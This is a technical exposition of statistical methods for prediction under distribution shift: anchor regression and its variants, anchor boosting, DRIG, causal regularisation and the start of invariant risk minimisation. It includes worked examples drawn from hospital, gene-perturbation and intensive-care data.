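When A is a label, $\Pi_A$ replaces each value with the mean of its environment, so step 2 adds $(\sqrt\gamma-1)$ times the environment's mean to each value. With $\gamma=9$, a centred dose of 1.5 at a hospital with a mean of 1 becomes 3.5. The patient is still 0.5 above the hospital's mean, but that mean is now three times as far from the overall average. The transformed data come from the magnified population in the proof.

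Londschien and colleagues write the same objective as a sum over environments $e$, with $n_e$ patients and mean residual $\bar r_e$ in each:

$$\sum_e \Big[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i - x_i^\top b)^2 + (\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big].$$

This form shows that the fit needs only each environment's patient count, means and matrix of cross-products. Hospitals could therefore fit anchor regression jointly without sharing patient records, and a single pass over the data is enough for all values of γ.

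The factor $n_e$ gives large environments more weight in the penalty. In the intensive-care data, one American database contributes 188,257 of the roughly 400,000 stays in the six main databases, so it would get nearly half the weight in a penalty weighted by stays. Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise equal weights when the environments differ greatly in size. Equal weights also change the shape of the robustness set, because shifts that occurred only in small environments count for more.

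For the lasso version with equal weights and normal noise, the worst-case error exceeds the best possible value by an amount at most of the order of $s\,(\log d + \log m)/n_{\min}$, where $s$ is the number of nonzero coefficients, $d$ the number of covariates, $m$ the number of environments and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smallest environment. Adding observations to the largest environment does not improve this bound.

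Software for step 3 also prints standard errors and p-values, but hidden confounding makes them invalid even when all variables are normal.

### Choosing the anchor

The anchor determines which differences the predictor guards against. The hospital is the right anchor for a model meant to work at new hospitals, and the batch is the right anchor when the concern is differences between laboratory batches. Including the same variable as a covariate instead gives the solution at $\gamma=0$, which has no protection against shifts.

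Time is often a reasonable anchor because nothing in the system can influence it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington from the weather and used the date as the anchor, with one level per day. They left the date out of the predictor, which is sensible because future dates do not appear in the training data. With a numerical anchor such as the year of admission, $P_A$ captures only a linear trend. Londschien and colleagues instead use a flexible curve over the years, so $P_A$ can also capture a mean residual that rises and falls.

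In the intensive-care data, the obvious anchor is the database, but it has only a few levels. The type of admission, the ward and the type of insurance are also candidates, since hospitals record them at the start of a stay. Adding them widens the set of shifts the method covers, which helps only if the new hospitals differ in these ways.

### When the anchor is noisy

Sometimes the data contain only a rough measurement of the variable A that differs between environments. For instance, postcode may be the only indicator of patients' socioeconomic status. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* analyses the effect of replacing A in the objective with a proxy $W = \beta A + \text{noise}$.

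With one anchor of variance 1, let ρ be the share of the variance of $W$ that comes from A. The part of the residual that $W$ explains is only ρ times the part that A explains, so the penalty is too small by that factor. The robustness set shrinks from $\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]\le\gamma$ to

$$\mathbb{E}[\nu^2] \le 1 + (\gamma-1)\rho,$$

where ν is the value of the anchor in the new environment. At $\gamma=5$ and $\rho=0.5$ the guarantee covers squared shifts up to 3 instead of 5. A user who knew ρ could compensate with $\gamma=9$. But a single proxy does not determine ρ, and a wrong guess gives the wrong radius. Setting $\gamma=11$ in the belief that $\rho=0.4$ covers squared shifts up to 3 if ρ is really 0.2 and up to 9 if it is 0.8. With several anchors the noise also distorts the shape of the set, and in general no value of γ restores it.

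Noise in the anchor matters much less for full invariance. In the population, a residual that is uncorrelated with $W$ is also uncorrelated with $A$, as long as $W$ responds to every component of $A$. A noisy anchor therefore still identifies the solution at $\gamma\to\infty$, but a finite $\gamma$ no longer gives the exact size of the shifts covered.

Two proxies $W$ and $Z$ with independent errors solve the problem. For one-dimensional proxies, the penalty uses

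$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_b,W)\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_b,Z)}{\mathrm{Cov}(W,Z)}$$

in place of the explained part of the residual. The errors drop out of all three covariances, and the result equals the penalty with the true anchor. Both proxies must respond to every component of A. If one measures income and the other measures education, neither helps to correct the noise in the other. In a small sample the expression can also come out negative, because the two estimated covariances on top may differ in sign.

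The same work tests these estimators on hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities, with temperature as the proxy and a different season held out each time. Cross-validation chose no penalty in 11 of the 20 combinations of city and season. In the other nine, the mean squared error was 0.531 with the penalty, about 1% lower than the 0.537 with OLS. The two-proxy version also scored 0.531, but the experiment is a weak test of the second proxy because the added noise made up only a tenth of each proxy's variance.

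Targeted anchor regression is a variant that uses the anchor's mean and variance in the new environment, if the user knows them. Its robustness set is an ellipsoid centered on the expected shift instead of on zero. Given the temperatures of the held-out season, the method reached 0.525 and beat OLS in eight of the nine cases.

### Yes-or-no and censored outcomes

Squared error suits a continuous response, but many hospital models predict whether an event will happen. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, replace the squared error with the negative log-likelihood and the residual with the score residual. To get a score residual, one adds an extra intercept to the fitted model and differentiates the log-likelihood of a single observation with respect to it, at the value zero. The loss for $n$ patients is

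$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i + \frac{\xi}{n}\,\lVert \Pi_A r\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the log-likelihood of patient $i$, $r$ is the vector of score residuals and ξ is the weight of the penalty.

In linear regression with normal noise, the score residual is the ordinary residual divided by the noise standard deviation, and setting $\xi = (\gamma-1)/2$ gives anchor regression. In logistic regression, the score residual is the outcome, coded 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability. If the anchors are hospitals, the penalty then compares each hospital's predicted number of events with the number that occurred. For survival times, the residual is the event indicator minus the estimated cumulative hazard, so the method also handles patients whose follow-up ends before the event.

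The guarantee is weaker than in the linear case. As ξ grows, the mean of the score residual becomes the same for every value of the anchor, provided that this mean is linear in A, as it always is when A encodes environment labels. The residual's variance and the rest of its distribution may still differ between anchor values. The limit does not identify the causal coefficients, even when the anchor is a valid instrument.

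Kook and colleagues tested the method on house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, leaving out one town at a time. Moderate penalties improved predictions for the hardest areas, such as Beacon Hill, and worsened them for most others. This tradeoff fits the linear theory, but the evidence comes from one small dataset.

### Anchor boosting

Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Londschien and colleagues adapt it to anchor regression by replacing $x_i^\top b$ with a sum of trees $f(x_i)$ in the loss

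$$\tfrac12\lVert y-f\rVert^2 + \tfrac12(\gamma-1)\lVert \Pi_A(y-f)\rVert^2.$$

The algorithm runs as follows when the anchor is a hospital label:

1. Start by predicting the overall mean of $y$ for every patient.
2. Calculate the negative gradient of the loss. For each patient, this is the patient's own residual plus $(\gamma-1)$ times the mean residual at the hospital.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts the negative gradient from the covariates, and keep its grouping of patients into leaves.
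4. Recalculate the leaf values with a second-order step, $\hat\beta = -(L^\top \mathcal{H} L)^{-1}L^\top g$. Here $L$ marks which patient is in which leaf, $g$ is the gradient and $\mathcal{H} = I + (\gamma-1)\Pi_A$ is the matrix of second derivatives.
5. Add a tenth of the new tree to the prediction, and return to step 2.

Step 4 finds the best leaf values for the given grouping, since the loss is quadratic. It has to solve for them jointly, because patients in different leaves can belong to the same hospital. With trees of depth 3, this is a system of at most eight equations.

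A small example shows why the second-order step is necessary. Suppose a leaf contains a hospital's only two patients, with residuals of 1 and 3, and $\gamma=5$. Their negative gradients are $1+4\cdot2=9$ and $3+4\cdot2=11$. Ordinary boosting would give the leaf their average, 10. The second-order step divides their sum, 20, by $2+4\cdot2=10$ and gives 2, the hospital's mean residual and the correct value. The ordinary leaf value is too large by a factor of $\gamma$ in this example, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the errors would grow from step to step once $\gamma$ exceeds 20.

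Londschien and colleagues first tried the algorithm without the second-order step. They had to lower the learning rate as γ increased, which required more trees, and for γ of 50 or more the algorithm diverged even at a learning rate of 0.001. With the second-order step, the usual learning rate works, and fitting 1,000 trees to a million observations with 100 covariates takes 30 to 60 seconds on 32 processor cores.

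For yes-or-no outcomes, they use score residuals with a probit model, in which the normal distribution function turns the linear predictor into a probability. The score residual of a logistic model never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the penalty flattens out for badly wrong predictions. For a single observation, the logistic loss stops being convex once γ exceeds 2, and second-order steps may then go in the wrong direction. The probit residual keeps growing with the error, and the loss for a single observation stays convex at every γ.

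No theorem like the linear one exists for anchor boosting. The linear proof requires the residual to be a linear combination of noise and shift, and the residual of a tree is not. γ is therefore only a tuning parameter, and $\gamma=5$ does not mean that the model is robust to squared shifts five times as large as those in training. A preliminary result covers constant risk at an infinite radius, but no result covers finite radii. Trees have one practical advantage under large shifts, which is that they predict constant values outside the range of the training data. A linear model extrapolates without limit, which is right only if the linear model is true.

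### Common mistakes

The most harmful mistake is to use an anchor that the outcome influences, such as diagnosis codes, which hospitals assign at the end of a stay. Suppose the anchor in the small model is a noisy copy of Y. As γ grows, the residual becomes uncorrelated with the anchor and therefore with Y, so the coefficient approaches $b = \mathrm{Var}(Y)/\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = 12/5 = 2.4$. OLS gives 1.67 and the causal coefficient is 1, so the penalty moves the coefficient away from the causal value. At a hospital that prescribes at level $t$, the error then grows by $1.96\,t^2$, compared with $0.44\,t^2$ for OLS. Milder violations can be harmless, and in the intensive-care data anchoring on diagnosis codes still helped at some hospitals. Bühlmann and Ćevid note that principal components of the covariates are also poor anchors, because they are functions of X and so cannot be exogenous.

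A penalty of zero is weak evidence of robustness when the anchor has few levels. A label with six levels gives at most five independent differences in means, while the intensive-care models have 100 to 200 covariates, so some $b$ can usually make the mean residual zero at every training hospital. For the same reason, the infinite radius does not recover the causal coefficients. Shen and colleagues point out that labels can serve as valid instruments only if there are more environments than covariates.

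Too many levels also cause problems. If every patient has a separate level, $\Pi_A$ is the identity matrix and every positive γ returns OLS. With a few patients per level, the mean residuals are mostly noise, which the penalty treats as a shift.

Standardising the covariates and the response within each environment removes the differences that anchor regression needs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues had this problem with gene expression data from 13 human tissues. The data were already normalised within each tissue, so every tissue had a mean of zero and the tissue label was useless as an anchor. They instead used other recorded covariates, such as sex and genotyping platform, as anchors.

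The penalty also ignores differences in variance, which DRIG uses. If two hospitals prescribe the same average dose but one varies it far more between patients, their mean residuals are equal for every $b$, so anchor regression returns OLS at every positive γ. Unequal noise is also a problem, because the hospital with the largest error may simply have patients who are harder to predict. Londschien and colleagues found that errors differed between hospitals by far more than anchor regression reduced them, so the size of the error was a poor guide to the size of the shift.

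## Fitting DRIG when variances shift as well as means

Anchor regression compares hospitals by their mean residuals. DRIG compares them by their mean squared residuals, which also reflect differences in variance. Let $R_e(b)=\mathbb{E}[(Y^e-b^\top X^e)^2]$ be the expected squared error of the coefficients $b$ in environment $e$, let environment 0 be the reference environment, and let the weights $\omega_e$ sum to 1. Shen and colleagues define the DRIG coefficients as the minimiser of

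$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma(b) = R_0(b) + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e\big(R_e(b)-R_0(b)\big).$$

The sum is the weighted excess risk, the amount by which the average error over all environments exceeds the error in the reference environment. The solution is OLS on the reference data alone at $\gamma=0$ and OLS on the pooled data at $\gamma=1$. As $\gamma$ grows, the gradient of the average risk must match the gradient of the reference risk, hence the "invariant gradients" in the name.

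### The worst-case theorem

The structural model is the linear one behind anchor regression, with the hidden confounders moved into the noise. With $Z=(X,Y)$ in one column, it is

$$Z^e = BZ^e+\varepsilon^e.$$

The matrix $B$ is the same in every environment. The components of $\varepsilon^e$ may be correlated, since a hidden confounder enters several of them, and their distribution may differ between environments. Let $S^e=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^e\varepsilon^{e\top}]$ be the second-moment matrix of the noise. In a test environment, a vector $v$ with some other distribution takes the place of $\varepsilon^e$. The theorem is

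$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma(b) = \max_{v:\ \mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\,\preceq\, S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S^e-S^0)} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big].$$

For the proof, solve the equations to get $Z^e=(I-B)^{-1}\varepsilon^e$. The residual is then $w^\top\varepsilon^e$ with $w^\top=(-b^\top,1)(I-B)^{-1}$, and so $R_e(b)=w^\top S^e w$. Putting this into the objective gives

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma(b)=w^\top\Big[S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S^e-S^0)\Big]w.$$

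The error in a test environment is $w^\top\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]w$. The bound on the second-moment matrix of $v$ keeps this error at or below $\mathcal{L}_\gamma(b)$. The error equals $\mathcal{L}_\gamma(b)$ when $v$ is normal with mean zero and its second-moment matrix equals the bound.

The proof for anchor regression required the shift to be independent of the noise so that a cross term vanished. Here $v$ is the whole noise vector, so there is no cross term. An intervention may therefore multiply the noise instead of adding to it, or depend on how ill the patient is, as long as the second moments stay within the bound.

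That condition is strict where the training environments agreed. In the small model of drug dose and hidden illness, the noise in X is $t+H+\varepsilon_X$ and the noise in Y is $2H+\varepsilon_Y$. At prescribing level $t$, their second moments are $t^2+2$ and 5, and their expected product is 2. If the training hospitals differ only in $t$, the radius raises only the second moment of the X noise. A new hospital with stronger confounding, where the expected product is 2.5 and the second moment of the Y noise is still 5, is outside the bound at every γ. The bound minus its matrix would have a zero on the diagonal and a nonzero entry in the same row, so it could not be positive semidefinite.

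### The reference environment

The theorem requires $S^0\preceq S^e$ for every $e$, so the reference environment must have the smallest noise in every direction. The same order then holds between the second-moment matrices of the observed variables, $G^e=\mathbb{E}[Z^eZ^{e\top}]$, so a user can check the condition without knowing $B$ by computing the smallest eigenvalue of each $G^e-G^0$. Most interventions leave some direction unchanged, where the true eigenvalue is zero and sampling error often makes the estimate negative. A slightly negative eigenvalue is therefore weak evidence against the assumption, but a clearly negative one means that the chosen reference is wrong or that no valid one exists.

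In a gene experiment, the unperturbed cells are the natural reference, but there may be no such reference among hospitals, and a wrong choice can leave the objective without a minimum. Suppose X has a second moment of 2 in the chosen reference and 1.5 on average. The coefficient of $b^2$ in the objective is then $2-0.5\gamma$, which is negative for γ above 4. The objective then has no minimum, and a program that solves for a zero gradient returns the maximum.

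Shen and colleagues avoid this by replacing $R_0(b)$ with $\min_e R_e(b)$. The two are equal when a reference environment exists. Even when none does, the objective with the minimum equals the pooled risk plus $\gamma-1$ times the gap between the average and the smallest risk, so it is never smaller than the pooled risk for $\gamma\ge1$.

The condition $\gamma\ge1$ also matters for convexity, because the smallest risk enters the objective with the factor $1-\gamma$. When this factor is negative, the minimum over environments becomes a maximum, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Each function is convex if there is a group of "small" environments whose matrices lie below the weighted average and below those of all environments outside the group. Gradient descent then finds the global minimum. With a single reference environment, the objective is one convex quadratic for every $\gamma\ge0$.

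Under this weaker assumption, the exact worst-case theorem needs one more condition, which depends on the solution. Shen and colleagues drew 10,000 random triples of environments, none of which contained a reference, and the extra condition held at $\gamma=4$ in 3,480 of them. If no reference exists, the DRIG loss still lies between the worst-case risks over two robustness sets. But the gap between the two grows with $\gamma$, so the guarantee gets looser as the user asks for more protection.

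### When DRIG equals anchor regression

Suppose the noise in environment $e$ is $\varepsilon+\mu^e$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and the same distribution in every environment, and the reference environment has $\mu^0=0$. Then $S^e-S^0=\mu^e\mu^{e\top}$, and the excess risk $R_e(b)-R_0(b)$ is the squared mean residual in environment $e$. The DRIG objective is then the pooled risk plus $\gamma-1$ times the average squared mean residual, which is the anchor regression objective with the environment label as anchor.

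If the intervention also varies within an environment, the noise is $\varepsilon+\delta^e$ with a random shift $\delta^e$, independent of ε, whose mean is $\mu^e$. The two methods then have different bounds on the second moments of the test noise:

$$\text{anchor: } \sum_e\omega_eS^e+(\gamma-1)\sum_e\omega_e\,\mu^e\mu^{e\top},\qquad \text{DRIG: } \sum_e\omega_eS^e+(\gamma-1)\sum_e\omega_e\big(\mu^e\mu^{e\top}+\mathrm{Cov}(\delta^e)\big).$$

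Both contain everything seen in training on average. Beyond that, anchor regression magnifies only the mean shifts and DRIG magnifies the variances as well.

DRIG and anchor regression differ most when there are several covariates and few environments. In an example with a reference environment and one perturbed environment, weighted equally, the perturbation adds 1 on average to the first covariate and 0 to the second, with a variance of 1 in each. At $\gamma=5$, DRIG covers shifts with a second moment of up to 5 in the first covariate and 2.5 in the second, while anchor regression covers up to 3 and 0.5. Raising $\gamma$ increases anchor regression's bound for the first covariate but not for the second, because the second covariate's mean did not shift.

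### A worked example at γ = 5

The first example of Shen and colleagues has one covariate with a causal coefficient of 2. In the reference environment, $X=\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=2X+\varepsilon_Y$, where the two noise terms have variance 1 and covariance 0.5 because of a hidden confounder. The second training environment adds a shift to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so its second moment is $0.25+1=1.25$. If a test environment shifts X with second moment $q$ and $u=b-2$, the expected squared error is

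$$(1+q)\,u^2-u+1,$$

and the best coefficient for a known $q$ has $u=1/(2+2q)$.

With equal weights and $\gamma=5$, DRIG covers shifts up to $q=5\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1.25=3.125$, while anchor regression covers shifts up to $q=0.625+4\cdot\tfrac12\cdot0.25=1.125$. Group DRO minimises the larger of the two training errors, which is always the error in the shifted environment, so it covers shifts up to $q=1.25$.

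| Second moment of the test shift | Pooled OLS, $b=2.31$ | Anchor, $b=2.24$ | Group DRO, $b=2.22$ | DRIG, $b=2.12$ | Causal, $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 3.125 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

DRIG has the lowest error of the five at $q=3.125$, the edge of its robustness set, and has lower error than the causal coefficient until $q=7.25$. It does slightly worse than anchor regression at the strength of shift that occurred in training, and clearly worse with no shift.

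Comparing the two methods at the same γ overstates DRIG's advantage under large shifts, because DRIG's robustness set is larger. With a single covariate, anchor regression at $\gamma=21$ gives exactly the same coefficient as DRIG at $\gamma=5$. The case for DRIG is stronger when the mean barely shifts. If the mean shift is 0.1 instead of 0.5, anchor regression at $\gamma=5$ gives 2.33, nearly the same as pooled OLS, and needs $\gamma=405$ to match DRIG. At that γ, sampling error in the environment means would dominate the fit.

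In a simulation with 10 covariates and three perturbed training environments, Shen and colleagues also let each method use the best γ for each test environment. DRIG still had a lower worst-case error than anchor regression, so at least in this simulation, DRIG's advantage comes from the shape of its robustness set as well as the set's size.

The second example also shifts Y, by an amount correlated with the shift in X, so the causal coefficient no longer has a constant error. When the test shift has 2.5 times the second moments of the training shift, the error is 0.96 for DRIG and 1.01 for anchor regression, both at $\gamma=5$, and 1.15 for the causal coefficient.

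Group DRO does well in the table because the environment with the largest error also has the largest shift in X. Extra noise in Y breaks this link. In the small model, suppose one hospital has $t=0$, one has $t=1$, and a third has $t=0$ but its laboratory adds measurement noise of variance 9 to the blood value. The third hospital has the largest error for any sensible $b$, so group DRO fits that hospital alone and returns $b=2$, which gives no protection against shifts in prescribing. In the DRIG objective, the third hospital's noise adds a term that does not depend on $b$. With equal weights and $\gamma=5$, the DRIG coefficient is 1.55. The noise term is independent of $b$ only if Y does not affect the covariates, because otherwise the noise in Y would reach them too.

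### Equal second moments

In the small model, the two training hospitals, at $A=+1$ and $A=-1$, have the same risk for every $b$. Group DRO therefore returned OLS, and DRIG does too, because the excess risk is zero at every γ. Anchor regression still moves towards the causal coefficient on these data.

The reference assumption does not rule out this failure. The two matrices $S^e$ are equal, so each is at most the other in the Loewner order and either hospital qualifies as the reference. The worst-case theorem still holds, but the robustness set contains only shifts up to $t^2=1$, whatever the value of γ. Shen and colleagues state that for additive interventions the robustness set of DRIG contains that of anchor regression, but this example shows that the statement needs an unshifted reference.

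Adding a third hospital at $A=0$ repairs the fit. With equal weights the average squared shift is 2/3, DRIG covers squared shifts up to $2\gamma/3$, and

$$b^\gamma=\frac{\gamma+6}{\gamma+3},$$

which is 1.75 at $\gamma=1$ (pooled OLS), 1.375 at $\gamma=5$, and tends to 1. Anchor regression gives the same coefficients on these three hospitals.

If two equally weighted environments differ only in their means, subtracting the pooled means, which is the first step of anchor regression, puts them at equal distances on either side of zero. Their second moments are then equal, so DRIG gives the same estimate for every $\gamma$. Centring every environment on the means of the reference environment avoids the problem. For the hospitals at $-1$ and $+1$, with the first as reference, the shifts become 0 and 2, and the DRIG coefficient is $1+1/(\gamma+1)$, or 1.17 at $\gamma=5$. The robustness set is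 then centred on the first hospital instead of on the overall average, and covers prescribing levels from about $-4.2$ to $2.2$. The choice of origin is therefore a modelling decision, and it is worth checking that $\sum_e\omega_e(G^e-G^0)$ is not close to zero before interpreting a flat path.

### Computing the estimate

If there is a reference environment, no iterative optimisation is necessary:

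1. Subtract the reference environment's means from X and Y in every environment.
2. Compute the matrix $G^e$ of average products of the centred variables for each environment, and check the eigenvalues of $G^e-G^0$.
3. Form $G^\gamma=G^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(G^e-G^0)$.
4. Solve $G^\gamma_{xx}\,b=G^\gamma_{xy}$, where the subscripts pick out the block for the covariates and the column of their products with Y.
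5. For a new patient, subtract the reference means from the covariates, apply $b$, and add the reference mean of Y.

As with anchor regression, one pass over the data is enough to fit DRIG for all values of γ. When there is no reference environment, Shen and colleagues minimise the version with $\min_e R_e(b)$ by gradient descent, with 10,000 Adam steps.

The effect of a given $\gamma$ depends on the environment weights. The gene experiment below has 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten perturbed environments of 100 to 500 cells each. With equal weights on the eleven environments, $\gamma=10$ multiplies the average perturbation across the perturbed environments by about 9. With weights proportional to the number of cells, it multiplies the average perturbation across the perturbed cells by between about 0.8 and 3. Shen and colleagues suggest either choice when nothing is known about the test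 environment.

DRIG estimates whole second-moment matrices and magnifies their differences, so it needs more data than a method based on means. When the noise is normal, the error of the estimated coefficients is at most of order $\sqrt{p/n_{\min}}$, where $p$ is the number of covariates and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest environment. The constant in this bound is larger when the environments have large second moments.

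DRIG can also use a continuous anchor, such as the year of admission. Shen and colleagues subtract the parts of X and Y that the anchor explains, apply DRIG to the remainder, and add a separate penalty, with its own weight λ, on the part of the residual that the anchor explains. The objective can also be applied to nonlinear predictors, and DRIG had the lowest errors in two simulations with cubic polynomials. But as Yang and colleagues note, the worst-case theorem covers only linear structural models with linear predictors.

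### Gene perturbations and intensive care

The larger of the two real-data experiments uses RPE1 cells, a line of human retinal cells. The experimenters perturbed one gene at a time with CRISPR and measured gene expression in single cells. Shen and colleagues kept the 10 genes with the highest expression and predicted one from the other nine. They picked as the response a gene whose perturbation barely changed the variance of the others, which suggests that it does not influence them. They trained on the 11,485 unperturbed cells and on ten environments, each with one of the 10 genes perturbed.

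Shen and colleagues had hundreds of further environments for testing, in which other, unobserved genes were perturbed. They used the 50 where OLS fitted to the unperturbed cells had the largest errors. The worst-case error of DRIG on these fell as γ increased and levelled off at around $\gamma=5$. Anchor regression showed the same pattern with a generally larger worst-case error. Group DRO did worse than both once γ was positive. DRIG beat anchor regression and group DRO in most of the 50 environments, and by more at larger γ.

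The 50 test environments were chosen as the worst cases for the fit at $\gamma=0$, which favours every method that moves away from that fit. The experiment is therefore good evidence about large shifts but little evidence of how often they occur. As $\gamma$ increased, the error fell steadily in some test environments, fell and then rose in some, and rose from the start in others. Yang and colleagues used the same experimental setup and found the lowest worst-case error in most settings when they combined DRIG with a penalty based on their synthetic environments.

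The second experiment predicts a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care. The training data came from 784 patients in four regions of the United States, with each region treated as an environment, and the test data came from 67 patients at a Boston hospital. Of the 31 covariates, 14 only indicate whether a measurement is missing. No region qualified as a reference environment. DRIG had a lower test error than pooled OLS for suitable values of γ, while anchor regression and group DRO did not improve on OLS.

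I would not put much weight on this result when deciding what a hospital should deploy, because the 67 test patients come from one hospital and so form a single test environment. A few unusual patients can also decide the ranking. The training sample is far too small for the finite-sample bound to apply. With standardised covariates, the bound requires at least about 64 patients per covariate in each environment, or nearly 2,000 per region, and the regions had about 200 each. The result still suggests that DRIG can help when its reference assumption fails.

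### Causal regularisation

Causal regularisation also penalises a difference in risk between environments. The original method, by Kania and Wit, needed an unperturbed reference environment and a linear system. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, published in November 2026, drops both requirements when there are two training environments.

Let $G_\Delta$ be the difference between the two second-moment matrices of the covariates, and let $b^*$ be a coefficient vector at which the gradient of the risk difference $R_1(b)-R_2(b)$ is zero. If neither environment dominates the other, this difference curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so minimising it makes no sense. The method therefore replaces each eigenvalue of $G_\Delta$ with its absolute value, which gives a positive semidefinite matrix $|G_\Delta|$, and minimises

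$$\tfrac12\big(R_1(b)+R_2(b)\big)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,(b-b^*)^\top|G_\Delta|\,(b-b^*).$$

This objective is also a worst-case risk. Its robustness set contains every distribution of (X, Y) whose second-moment matrix is at most

$$\tfrac12(M_1+M_2)+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}M_\Delta^+,$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the second-moment matrices of (X, Y) in the two environments and $M_\Delta^+$ is the second-moment matrix of a shift that moves X by $s$ and Y by $s^\top b^*$, with $\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]=|G_\Delta|$. The proof is the last step of the proof for DRIG, applied directly to the second-moment matrix of (X, Y). No structural equation appears anywhere. The relation between X and Y may be nonlinear, and the two environments may even have different causal graphs.

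When one environment does dominate the other, causal regularisation is equivalent to DRIG. If the two environments are equally weighted, causal regularisation at $\gamma$ gives the same coefficients as DRIG at $\gamma+1$. The method is new only when there is no reference environment. In that case, the absolute values can make the solution depend on the units of the covariates. Suppose two environments differ only in the expected product of two covariates, so that $G_\Delta$ has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. Then $|G_\Delta|$ is the identity matrix. If the first covariate is recorded in units half as large, its values double and $|G_\Delta|$ becomes twice the identity, whereas converting the original penalty to the new units would give diagonal entries 4 and 1. Without a further penalty, DRIG and anchor regression make the same predictions in any units.

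Because causal regularisation relies on second moments, it also has the earlier problem with the symmetric hospitals. At $A=+1$ and $A=-1$, $G_\Delta$ is zero, so the penalty vanishes and the method returns OLS at every γ.

Anchor regression fails when there are too few environments for the number of covariates. In one simulation, $X_1$ causes Y and Y causes $X_2$, so the causal coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1 and 0. The first environment shifts $X_1$ and the second shifts $X_2$. As γ grows, the estimates from causal regularisation move towards the causal coefficients. Anchor regression with the environment label as its anchor has only one constraint for the two coefficients, so its estimates approach different values.

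### What the causal assumptions add

DRIG's identity also holds without the causal model. Any vector $Z$ satisfies $Z=BZ+\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon=(I-B)Z$, so a structural model that does not restrict the noise allows every distribution. In terms of the observed variables, the guarantee covers every distribution whose second-moment matrix is at most $G^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(G^e-G^0)$.

Read this way, the robustness set is larger than the set of prescribing shifts that motivated it. With training hospitals at $-1$, 0 and $+1$, the set contains a hospital at $t=0$ where the drug has half its usual effect on Y, for any $\gamma\ge1$. That hospital's Y varies less, and the error of every $bX$ stays below the bound. A hospital where the drug has 1.5 times its usual effect is outside the set at every $\gamma$.

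The causal assumptions help the user judge whether the next hospital will be in the set. If hospitals differ only in prescribing policy and the equations hold, the user can work out from a planned policy how large γ has to be. If the new hospital differs in how ill its patients are, no value of γ is large enough to cover it. A user without a causal model has to assume instead that second moments will keep changing in the same directions as before, which is a substantial assumption even though it involves no causal graph.

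Interpreting the coefficients as causal effects requires further assumptions. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* proves that the limit for large γ is the causal coefficient vector if $G_\Delta$ is invertible and two invariances hold. First, the mean of Y given its direct causes must be linear and the same in every environment. Second, the expected product of each covariate with the causal residual must be the same in every environment. If $G_\Delta$ is invertible, the second invariance is sufficient without the first, and it can hold despite hidden confounding. In the small model, the product of the dose and the causal residual has expectation 2 at every prescribing level. The second invariance fails when the environments act on Y. In a simulation with a shift in Y and a covariate that Y influences, the path led to estimated coefficients of 0.44 and −0.92 instead of the causal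 1 and 0. These estimates are useful for prediction because the second covariate carries information about the shift in Y.

The same work tests the causal interpretation on a light tunnel, a physical device with a known causal graph in which five of 17 covariates directly affect the response. It fitted models to 1,378 pairs of environments, and cross-validation chose no penalty for 521 of them. In the other 857, significance tests on the penalised fit wrongly flagged on average 3.8 of the 12 non-causes, slightly fewer than the 4.3 for OLS, and found about 3.2 of the five causes, as OLS did.

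For prediction, it used the RPE1 cells again, with the 11,485 unperturbed cells as one training environment and 1,120 cells with perturbations of four predictor genes as the other. It tested on all 417 remaining environments, not just the difficult ones. Cross-validation chose $\gamma=1.93$. OLS had the lower error in about 75% of the test environments, mostly by small margins, while causal regularisation made larger improvements in a few. With only 100 cells from each training environment, OLS was better in just 23%. An approximate classification put 121 test environments in the robustness set at $\gamma=0$ and another 77 in the set at the chosen $\gamma$. The remaining 219, more than half, were outside it, so the worst-case guarantee did not apply to them.

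## Requiring full invariance with IRM and other conditions

A guarantee with a radius always leaves some environments uncovered, and in the gene experiment it left out more than half of the test environments. Invariance methods have no radius, but they require different properties to be equal across environments and can select very different predictors from the same data.

### The IRM objective

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, split a predictor into two functions. A representation Φ turns the covariates into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. They use the word "classifier" for regression too. With $R_e$ for the expected error in environment $e$, IRM solves

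$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The constraint requires a single classifier $w$ on the features Φ to be the best one in each environment separately. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another show green pasture. If Φ keeps the colour of the background, the best classifier relies on it more in the second country, so no single $w$ satisfies the constraint. If Φ keeps only the shape of the animal, the same $w$ can be best in both countries.

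For squared error, the best classifier is the conditional mean of $Y$ given the features, so the constraint requires $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$ to be the same in all environments where $h$ occurs. The hope is that relations that stay fixed reflect how the world works. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) still defends invariance as a better guide to truth than likelihood.

### A cause and an effect as covariates

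The main example of Arjovsky and colleagues has one covariate that causes Y and one that Y causes:

$$X_1\leftarrow\varepsilon_1,\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\varepsilon_2.$$

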